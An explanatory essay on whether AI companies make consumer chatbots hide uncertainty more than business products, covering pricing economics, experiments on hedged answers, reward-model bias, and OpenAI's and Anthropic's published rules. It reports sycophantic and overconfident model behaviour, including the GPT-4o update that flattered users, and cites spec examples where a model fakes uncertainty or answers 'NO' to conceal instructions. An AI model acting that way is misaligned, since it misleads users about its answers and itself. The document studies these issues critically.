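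*Damaged Goods* (1996), by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes manufacturers that made a cheaper version of a product by degrading the better one. IBM's LaserPrinter E was nearly identical to its LaserPrinter but paused while printing, so it produced five pages a minute instead of ten. Intel's 486SX processor was a 486DX with the mathematics unit disabled. The paper also shows that this practice can leave everyone better off, including customers, because the cheaper version may reach people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

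An AI company could do something similar by marking doubtful answers in its business product but not in its consumer app. Suppose it has 100 consumers and 20 businesses, and an assistant without the marks is worth $20 to each of them. Adding the marks costs nothing and raises the assistant's worth to $22 for each consumer and $50 for each business. The company can't stop a business from buying the consumer version.

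If the company sells only the marked version, its best price is $22, which brings in $2,640 (120 × $22). If it sells a plain version at $20 and a marked one at $50, it earns $2,000 from consumers and $1,000 from businesses, for a total of $3,000. The table shows these options and what happens if consumers dislike the marks and value the marked version at only $17. Total value is what the products are worth to the people who get them.

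| Marked version's worth to a consumer | Versions on sale | Revenue | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $22 | Marked for everyone, at $22 | $2,640 | $3,200 |
| $22 | Plain at $20, marked at $50 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $17 | Marked for everyone, at $17 | $2,040 | $2,700 |
| $17 | Plain for everyone, at $20 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $17 | Plain at $20, marked at $50 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

When consumers like the marks, the split destroys $200 of value, because 100 people each lose something that was worth $2 to them and cost nothing to provide. The company splits the market anyway because it can then charge each business the full $50 the product is worth to it, up from $22. When consumers dislike the marks, the same two products at the same prices raise total value from $2,700 to $3,000, since each group gets the version it prefers. An outsider who knew the products and prices but not what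 consumers wanted couldn't tell which had happened.

If marking cost the company $3 in computation per customer, it would no longer be worth providing to consumers who gain only $2 from it. After subtracting that cost, marking everyone's answers would create $2,840 of value, while the split would create $2,940. So if Xing is right that estimating confidence is expensive, a plain consumer version may be a sensible way to save money rather than a damaged good.

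The number of businesses also matters. If consumers value the marked version at $22, the company gains $28 per business from the split and loses $2 per consumer. With 100 consumers, the split earns more only if there are at least eight businesses. OpenAI's shift towards business customers therefore weakens Xing's claim about consumer dominance but strengthens the incentive for versioning. But if consumers valued the marked version at more than $25, selling it to everyone would earn more than the split.

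There are two reasons to doubt that AI companies would do this. First, a rival could offer consumers the marked version for $21. Second, companies have other ways to keep businesses from buying the consumer version. A hospital needs an agreement about patient records and an administrator who can control staff accounts, so it wouldn't move its doctors to a consumer app just because the app marked its doubtful answers. A company that can separate the two groups this way can sell the marked version to consumers at $22 and to businesses at $50, and earn $3,200 without making the product worse.

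The example also measures the value of the marks by what customers would pay for them. If customers don't realise how often an app is wrong, they will pay too little, and the $2 will understate what they lose without the marks.

### When buyers can't see the quality

Both Xing's argument and the pricing example assume that a business can recognise a model that admits doubt at the right times. Suppose the business can't, and thinks there is an even chance that the marks are meaningless and the product is worth only $20 rather than $50. It will then pay about $35. If useful marks cost more than the extra $15 to produce, honest sellers will stop producing them. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using bad used cars as his example.

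Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants earned money for correct decisions. For each one, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. The ten systems changed every round, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

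The researchers varied the number of lemons and what participants could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was imperfect because a third of the lemons also had a high score. These lemons did well in tests but had learned from poor data and failed in actual use. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The accuracy someone could expect from delegating follows from the set-up:

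| Lemons among the ten systems | Choosing blindly | Choosing only systems with a high accuracy label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Without labels, people should have delegated only when lemons were rare. They did delegate less as lemons became more common, but not by nearly enough. Across the groups with and without labels, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons and about a third when there were nine. Those without labels overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped.

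The labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they improved their choice of system. They added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions with three lemons in the market and 0.8 with six. With nine lemons, Erlei and colleagues found no clear benefit. They also gave one group in the nine-lemon market full information about the systems, so that participants could always identify the one good system. This added about three correct answers per ten decisions, but participants still used the AI for only 58% of decisions, although it would almost certainly have beaten their own judgement.

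Prices were fixed and there were no real sellers, so the experiment couldn't show good products leaving the market. The researchers also didn't include how products express uncertainty in their measure of quality. But a supplier's calibration figures could mislead buyers much as the accuracy labels did, because a filter that works well on one set of questions can fail on another. A hospital can protect itself by testing a product on a few hundred of its own questions before buying it, but someone using a free app sees one answer at a time and may never learn which were wrong.

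## Whether consumers prefer confident answers

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer has to judge it partly by how confident it sounds. Xing assumes that consumers like confident answers so much that an app would lose them by admitting doubt. That assumption combines three claims: people trust confident answers more, rate them higher, and stop using products that admit doubt. Experiments support the claim about trust well. They also support the claim about ratings, most clearly when the alternative to a confident answer is no answer. There is little evidence that people stop using products that admit doubt, and one of the larger experiments suggests they don't.

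### Confident wording and trust

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely far less on an answer that openly admitted doubt than on one with a mild hedge. They would rely on an answer that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time and on one that began "I believe it's" 64% of the time, but nobody relied on one that began "I am not confident, maybe it's".

People's reliance on confident answers varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, half of them in English, with only the first words of an AI's reply. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79%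 in Japanese.

Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged replies than they did in English, probably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information. The models did hedge more in Japanese, but this gave readers little protection. In English, GPT-4o was wrong in 11.3% of the answers that it worded strongly. Multiplying that by the 66% reliance rate gives a 7.5% risk that someone relies on a confident error. For Japanese the risk is 11.7%. (The calculation combines two different sets of questions and assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones.)

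Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, even more than on emphatic ones. A company could therefore make its app seem reliable just by leaving out expressions of doubt.

Trust of this kind can do harm because people mostly can't tell good answers from bad ones. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with an AI model's answer and usually its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same measure was 75% to 78% for the probabilities that the models computed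 internally, which therefore contained useful information about errors that the wording of the explanations didn't convey.

Some participants saw explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them spot errors. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

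Hedges are more useful to people who can check other sources. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so they appeared on both right and wrong answers.

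| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Participant's final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

All four differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none between the first and third are. First-person hedges made people trust the system less and answer more questions correctly. A group without AI got 74.2% right, so the unhedged answers lowered accuracy and the first-person hedges reversed most of that drop. This result depends on the AI being wrong half the time, and a current product would be wrong far less often on most medical questions.

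The models in these experiments are out of date, and so are their error rates and phrasing. The findings about how readers react to hedged answers should stay valid longer, because they depend less on which model wrote the answers.

### Ratings of answers, hedges and "I don't know"

People may distrust a hedged answer and still be glad of the warning, so trust and satisfaction need to be measured separately. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured satisfaction with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated in October 2025. The 599 participants, all American adults, each read 18 questions and replies on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and some were deliberately false. In four of the five groups, either two or four of the replies were "I'm unable to answer that question". Nahar and colleagues call these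 replies refusals, but they are abstentions because they were attributed to missing or conflicting information.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with abstentions. The reported averages imply scores of about 3.8 out of 5 for a correct answer, 3.0 for a false one, and 1.2 for a bare abstention. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they weren't simply fooled into preferring them to abstentions.

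Giving a reason for an abstention, such as "I found conflicting information", raised its score to 1.9 when there were only two abstentions, but made no significant difference when there were four.

Like a right-or-wrong test, these scores reward guessing over abstaining. A guess certain to be wrong scores 3.0, while the best abstention scores 1.9. A company that tuned its app to maximise satisfaction with each reply would therefore never let it abstain, however unlikely the guess was to be right. But participants rated each answer immediately after reading it and faced no consequences for believing a false one. Someone who had acted on a wrong drug dose would presumably rate the answer lower.

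The evidence on hedged answers is consistent with this. *Relying on the Unreliable* also examined the human ratings that companies use to train models, and found that they were biased against expressions of doubt rather than in favor of expressions of certainty. If so, removing "I'm not sure" from an answer would raise its rating more than adding "definitely".

### How ratings become training

These preferences affect a product because companies train models on them. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the reward model learns to give hedged answers lower scores, and the chatbot learns to leave hedges out.

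*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models for this bias directly by attaching different confidence scores to identical responses. It found that the models rated a response higher when its confidence score was higher, whether the response was good or bad.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias in reward models newer than those of 2024. Every model tested preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with an expression of doubt, whereas an unbiased model would prefer the hedged one. Adding a hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%. The paper also describes a correction that adjusts a reward model's internal representation of uncertainty. With the correction, reward models favoured direct answers on questions where they could already identify the right one, and hedged answers where they couldn't.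 A company can therefore reduce the bias even if its raters' preferences stay the same.

Training on ratings explains overconfidence better than it explains a difference between business and consumer products. When the same trained model serves both the chat app and the business product, any bias against hedging affects both. The products would differ only if the company trained them separately or corrected the bias in only one.

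### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user feedback pushed a consumer product in a direction the company didn't want. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

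The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

Before the launch, expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

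This is good evidence that short-term approval can mislead a company about its own product. It provides little evidence about whether consumers prefer confidence, because a chatbot can agree with a user tentatively or tell them with certainty that they are wrong. The episode is also evidence against the idea that companies give consumers whatever they rate highly, since OpenAI withdrew a version that its test users had liked.

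### Agreement and warmth

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

An earlier version of the paper, from Cheng and colleagues (2025), describes one of the experiments, in which 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their choice from their past with an AI model for eight rounds. Each person got either a sycophantic model, which took their side, or one that didn't. Those with the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing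 to use it again.

So people sometimes prefer a chatbot that serves them badly, and say they would return to it. But in this experiment they preferred support for their own conduct. Someone who asks for a drug dose usually isn't defending a side, so the experiment can't show whether they would choose a confident figure over a tentative one.

Warmth is a different trait again. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the AI's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the result. The warmer models made more errors:

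| Questions | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The abstracts of the earlier version and the published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, both give a rise of 10 to 30 points. The averages in the earlier version are lower, but the gap between the warm and original models was larger in some conditions, reaching 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness.

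Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any retraining would have increased errors as much. They trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than before to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, also raised error rates, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

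People may also be less alert to errors from a friendly chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more with wrong answers from a warm chatbot than with wrong answers from a less warm one.

This evidence suggests another way a company's consumer and business products could come to differ in accuracy, though it doesn't show that consumers prefer confident answers. As described earlier, OpenAI used a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. If current models react to such prompts as the older ones did, a company that gave only its consumer app a friendlier personality could make it less accurate without deciding to hide doubt. This is only a possibility for any actual product, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested warm system prompts on just two openly available models.

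### Whether people stop using products that admit doubt

Xing's argument depends on consumers leaving, not just complaining. The best support comes from Kim and colleagues, whose participants wanted to use the search engine less when it said "I'm not sure" (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). One of them found it "very non-committal". But the system hedged half of its answers at random, which is close to the most annoying and least informative way to hedge. Participants didn't rate the system as significantly less able or trustworthy. Impersonal hedges, which were just as frequent, didn't reduce their wish to use it at all.

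Nahar and colleagues found that participants strongly disliked individual abstentions but didn't rate the AI system lower overall because of them. At the end of the session, participants rated the system on 13 measures, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it. The average rating didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though one system never abstained and others abstained on four of the 18 questions (22%). That rate is not far below the 30% that Xing thought would drive users away.

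One group preferred the system that never abstained. People with a strong need for closure, who agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain", rated it 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. If a company removed abstentions to keep these users, it would take protection away from the people who most need it.

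Both experiments measured intentions in a single sitting. The participants were paid to finish and had no rival app to switch to, and a small annoyance might matter more after a month of daily use. A direct test would randomly assign customers to two versions of the same app, only one of which shows when its answers are uncertain, and count how many in each group were still using it months later.

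Other evidence from real products is hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped switching automatically to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but that decision concerned speed as well as accuracy. The GPT-4o trial recorded what people liked in a more agreeable model. A company could have better data of its own, but the experiments give it no strong reason to expect that admitting a moderate amount of doubt would drive its users away.

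### Doubt that people accept

People differ in how much they want to hear about uncertainty. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember users' interaction preferences, cites an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke on science news. Readers who preferred to hear about uncertainty trusted scientists more when the article disclosed it. Such readers would also trust an app less if it didn't disclose its uncertainty.

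The wording of a hedge also matters. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when a system used impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but", people agreed with 70.9% of its hedged answers and 84.7% of its plain ones. So the hedges made people more careful about the hedged answers without putting them off the system as a whole. First-person hedges significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers, but impersonal ones did not, which is a drawback for a company that might otherwise choose them to avoid losing users.

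Where hedges appear may matter more than how they are phrased. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging in a task that people did turn by turn with an AI model. The researchers knew which of the model's turns were wrong, and when they hedged only those, people's acceptance of the errors fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% to 74%). When the hedges were instead based on the model's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and had no significant effect on either kind.

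This gives a company a commercial reason to improve calibration. Badly placed hedges make users trust good answers less and do little to stop them accepting bad ones. Placing hedges well avoids almost all of that loss of trust. If an app's hedges are close to random, users may prefer the app without them, and removing them may do little harm. As calibration improves, removing hedges becomes harder to justify, and users have less reason to want them gone.

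Users may be slow to give a company credit for caution, though. Nahar and colleagues found that when an AI sometimes said it couldn't answer, people rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of a system that answered everything. The researchers had expected that admitting its limits might make the AI more believable. A company that makes its app more selective would probably have to tell users so, perhaps by publishing how often the answers it does give are right.

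### Professionals and the public

The market will split as Xing predicts only if businesses value admitted doubt more than consumers do. The few studies of professionals here don't support this very well, although it would be natural to expect it of people who have training, other sources to check and a reputation to protect.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested three versions of a forecasting tool on people with expertise in planning nurses' shifts. The planners were less confident in their decisions when the tool showed how uncertain its forecast was, and adding its past performance didn't significantly restore their confidence. The uncertainty display frustrated some of them, but their overall ratings of the tool didn't differ significantly between versions. Members of the general public reacted similarly in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues,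 disliking the expression of doubt but tolerating the product. The planners' confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task, so losing some of it didn't necessarily make their schedules worse.

Expertise may help people use uncertain advice well, but not all doctors do. Erlei and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists made better decisions when an AI's advice was certain, but failed to adjust their views properly when it was uncertain. They also cite a study by Reverberi and colleagues in which endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, combined an AI's advice with their own judgement rationally.

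These studies involved specialised tools, and none tested the same chatbot answers on both professionals and the public, so they can't measure the difference between the two groups or rule one out. The groups also overlap, since a radiologist who uses a hospital tool at work may ask a free app about a child's rash at home. If people's tolerance for doubt depends mostly on temperament, as the results on need for closure suggest, a setting each user could change would suit them better than a different standard for each customer tier.

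Even if doctors and patients equally dislike answers that admit doubt, businesses may still buy more cautious products than consumers do, because the person who chooses a product for a business often isn't the one who uses it. A hospital manager will worry about wrong doses, but won't be the one reading "the guidelines do not contain the answer" during a shift. A consumer both chooses the app and uses it, and will notice a missing answer immediately, but may notice an error only later or never.

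## What the companies' written rules say about honesty in each product

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Most of the honesty rules in these documents apply to every customer, but OpenAI's document contains one explicit difference between customer groups. Contrary to Xing's prediction, OpenAI makes a firmer promise to consumers who use ChatGPT than to people who use its models through an employer or another company's app. That promise only partly covers the rule about admitting doubt.

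### Who can override which rule

OpenAI's Model Spec applies to the models in both ChatGPT and the API, so it needs a way to resolve conflicts between OpenAI's rules and what developers and users ask for. The October 2025 version gives every rule one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | What can override a rule at this level |
| --- | --- |
| Root | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's own instructions in the system prompt |
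| Developer | An explicit instruction from a developer or OpenAI |
| User | An explicit instruction from a user, a developer or OpenAI |
| Guideline | Any of these, or context that merely suggests a different preference |

A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, is enough to override the guideline against swearing, although the user never mentioned swearing.

Several honesty rules are at the user level, including "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and a rule about avoiding factual errors, but "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline. If a furniture shop tells its support bot to be brief and upbeat, the bot still shouldn't invent a delivery date, but it could take the instruction as a reason to leave out "I'm not sure". In Moon's experiment, a request for short replies nearly eliminated a small model's abstentions, which suggests that a bot could stop expressing uncertainty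 without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why truthfulness has the higher level. People need to be able to rely on it, so hints alone shouldn't change it, and anyone who wants something else has to ask openly. That reasoning seems to apply equally well to admitting doubt. But OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic, and the right amount of hedging does depend on context, since a novelist asking for dialogue doesn't want a warning after each line.

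### What a developer can make the model hide

The "Do not lie" rule prohibits the model from making false statements or deliberately withholding facts that would materially change what the user believes. Under the rule, the model should also be open about what it knows and how confident it is. But because the rule is at the user level, a developer can override it with an explicit instruction.

OpenAI gives the example of a company that has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want its users to know which model it runs on. The company tells the model to say that it doesn't know or to deflect the question. The model is supposed to comply, so when a user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, OpenAI marks "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as the correct reply. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, which it can enforce against the developer's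 account.

In Fred's reply, a business customer has made the model fake uncertainty, and the person asking can't tell this "I'm not sure" from a real one. Commentators who expect different standards for business and consumer customers worry about the opposite problem, consumer models that hide uncertainty.

A developer can also change the model's stance on a subject. In another example, the developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model presents that view as its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

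OpenAI justifies giving developers this freedom partly by saying it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. That is plausible for restrictions that users notice, such as a bot that won't discuss refunds, but much less so for a bot that hides how uncertain its answers are, because users who don't notice have no reason to leave.

OpenAI's own instructions can also lead a model to lie. The spec ranks possible responses to a question about confidential information from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the information. In one example, OpenAI's system prompt bans a word and marks the ban as strictly confidential. A user probing for the ban asks whether the model has recently seen a phrase from it, and the approved reply is "NO". OpenAI says such questions rarely come up in normal use. It also forbids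 lying to protect an instruction that isn't explicitly marked as confidential.

### The ranking of right, wrong and missing answers

Under "Express uncertainty", the model should mention doubt when it would or should affect what the user does. The doubt should be more explicit when the model is less sure or when an error could do more harm. This makes the standard depend on the question, much as Vempala suggested, and not on who is paying. The guideline also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

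1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Unlike right-or-wrong grading, OpenAI's ranking puts "no answer" above both kinds of wrong answer, so it gives a model a reason to abstain.

But a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next, and the best policy for an unsure model depends on that. The table gives three sets of scores for the outcomes, all consistent with OpenAI's order. The lower rows show what a well-calibrated model should do to get the highest average score.

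| | Mild errors | Costly errors | Unpopular hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −1 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Abstain when confidence is | below 20% | below 56% | below 23% |
| Hedge when confidence is | 20% to 80% | 56% to 91% | never |
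| Answer flatly when confidence is | above 80% | above 91% | above 23% |

For the first column, a hedged answer with probability p of being right averages 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p), which is above zero when p exceeds 0.2. A flat answer averages p − (1 − p), which is higher than the hedged answer's score when p exceeds 0.8.

So a company could follow this ranking both in a hospital tool that abstains below 56% confidence and in a chat app that guesses at 20%. It could even do so in an app that never hedges, if it believed that users got little value from hedged answers. Only the rest of the guideline weighs against never hedging, because such an app would conceal doubts that should affect what its users do.

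OpenAI's examples are more specific than its ranking. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. "It looks like ibuprofen" violates the spec, despite the mild hedge, and so does "I can't answer that". The model should instead say that the label is hard to read and ask for the drug's name. In another example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character string that a model can't reliably work out without a tool. The model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even after "I believe it's", and a worse one without that hedge.

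The model should normally express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think", and give percentages only if a user or developer asks for them. A business can therefore request a confidence figure beside each answer, but so can anyone using ChatGPT.

### The promise that covers only consumer products

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI lists commitments for its "first-party, direct-to-consumer products including ChatGPT". One is that customization, personalization and localization should never override any principle above the guideline level, except where localization is needed to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages API developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to do the same, but doesn't require it, because the principles "may not make sense in all cases". OpenAI's usage policies still apply to both groups.

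Under OpenAI's written rules, consumers get stronger protection than business customers. OpenAI has promised not to override "Do not lie" in the ChatGPT that a nurse uses at home, but a hospital could instruct its version of the model to withhold something from staff.

However, the promise doesn't cover a patient who asks a question in a clinic's app, because the clinic is an API developer. OpenAI points out that anyone can use its consumer products for a transparent experience, but that only helps people who suspect that the clinic's app isn't transparent.

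The spec also lets developers adjust how candid their apps are, but when a developer gives no instructions about honesty, it sets the same defaults for the API as for ChatGPT. A clinic's app is less candid than ChatGPT only if the clinic instructs it to be, and the clinic could instead make it more candid by asking for a warning on every uncertain answer.

The promise's wording is a little puzzling, because ordinary users can explicitly override user-level rules in their own chats. OpenAI states it more narrowly in its 2026 post, saying it will never use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. On that reading, the promise limits what OpenAI can do, and users can still ask for a one-sided essay.

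"Express uncertainty" is a guideline, so the promise doesn't protect it. But two of the user-level rules repeat part of its content. "Do not lie" requires the model to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. The rule on factual errors requires a model that isn't confident enough to look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. If OpenAI put "give your best guess and never say that it is a guess" in ChatGPT's system prompt, it would break the promise. If it wrote "keep caveats short", it probably wouldn't. The promise therefore rules out the most extreme version of the split, in which a consumer app is instructed to hide that it is guessing, but leaves OpenAI free to adjust how often and how strongly ChatGPT hedges.

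It also doesn't cover training, which could make a model admit doubt less often without any instruction to do so. A separate commitment in the spec is more relevant to that problem. OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Xing expects companies to keep consumer models confident so that users don't leave, and if this harmed users, it would go against that commitment. A company could still remove hedges if it sincerely believed users were better off with fewer of them. A lot therefore depends on how the company measures benefit, and the GPT-4o episode showed that thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure.

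### Later versions and the rules for teenagers

OpenAI has revised the spec at least three times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's release notes, the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes concern honesty, and the notes don't tie either to a customer tier.

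The October 2026 revision was larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found the chain of command fundamentally the same. He also reports that the section of commitments containing the consumer promise is unchanged. But individual rules can move between levels. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI demoted the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level.

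Users and developers can ask the model to take a particular perspective. But that revision clarifies that the model shouldn't infer this preference from what it thinks they want to hear, Newsroom America reports. In a consumer app, a model that followed this rule wouldn't treat a user's apparent taste for certainty as a request for one-sided answers.

OpenAI openly sets different rules by age. The system level of its Model Spec exists partly so that OpenAI can vary rules between products and kinds of user. In December 2025 the company added principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17, which developers and users can't override. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), describes them as extra safeguards grounded in developmental science.

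The rules for teenagers mainly restrict what the model will do with teenagers, so they are closer to refusal than to abstention. They show that OpenAI is willing to publish different rules for different groups of users when it has a defensible reason. It could also publish a different confidence threshold for each product.

### How closely the models follow the rules

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its written rules, the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

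| Model | Compliant replies |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The Thinking models, which are reasoning models, did better than the faster Instant models released around the same time. So if two groups of customers get different models, one group may see the spec followed more often even though the same rules apply to both. But the gap between the two newest models is only 3 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance with 596 prompts. Chance couldn't plausibly explain the 7-point gap between the two versions of GPT-5.

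Another limit is that the test's grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the highest-scoring model, so it may have graded its own answers too generously, although Guo and Wolfe did check the marking instructions against human judgements. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often similar questions come up. The test also has fewer than three prompts per clause, and these describe simple everyday situations and don't try to trick the model.

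Guo and Wolfe report improvement on honesty and transparency across these generations. The largest gap they mention is almost 30 points, between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, in the part of the spec that contains the rule on factual errors. None of these results compare ChatGPT with a business product.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. As a result, the two documents differ in what business customers can change about honesty.

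In its constitution, Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule for Claude, though it isn't one of the document's absolute prohibitions. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies. It should also be calibrated, which means being as sure of a claim as the evidence warrants, admitting when it doesn't know something, and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic applies these standards to Claude generally and sets no separate standard for its consumer apps.

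Anthropic calls developers "operators". An operator can give Claude another name and personality, limit it to certain subjects, and tell it to keep information private, including which company's model it is. An operator can't make Claude deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. So if Fred's developer had used Claude, the bot could have declined to say which model it ran on, but answering "I'm not sure" would presumably have counted as a lie.

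Operators still have a lot of influence over how much doubt users see. If an operator tells Claude to answer in one sentence, there is little room for a caveat, and if it tells Claude to answer only from certain documents, Claude will decline to answer more often. Under the constitution's protections for users, Claude should always be willing to tell them what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. Someone whose question falls outside a bot's permitted subjects then at least knows to ask elsewhere.

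The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, generally available models. Anthropic says it also trains some models for specialized uses that don't fully fit the document. The constitution therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent the company from giving a model made for one industry a different standard for admitting doubt. This exception isn't evidence that specialized models are less honest, since their standards could also be stricter.

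### The prompts behind the apps

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. These prompts don't apply to the API, where developers start with the trained model and write any instructions themselves. Outsiders can therefore see part of why app users and developers may get different answers.

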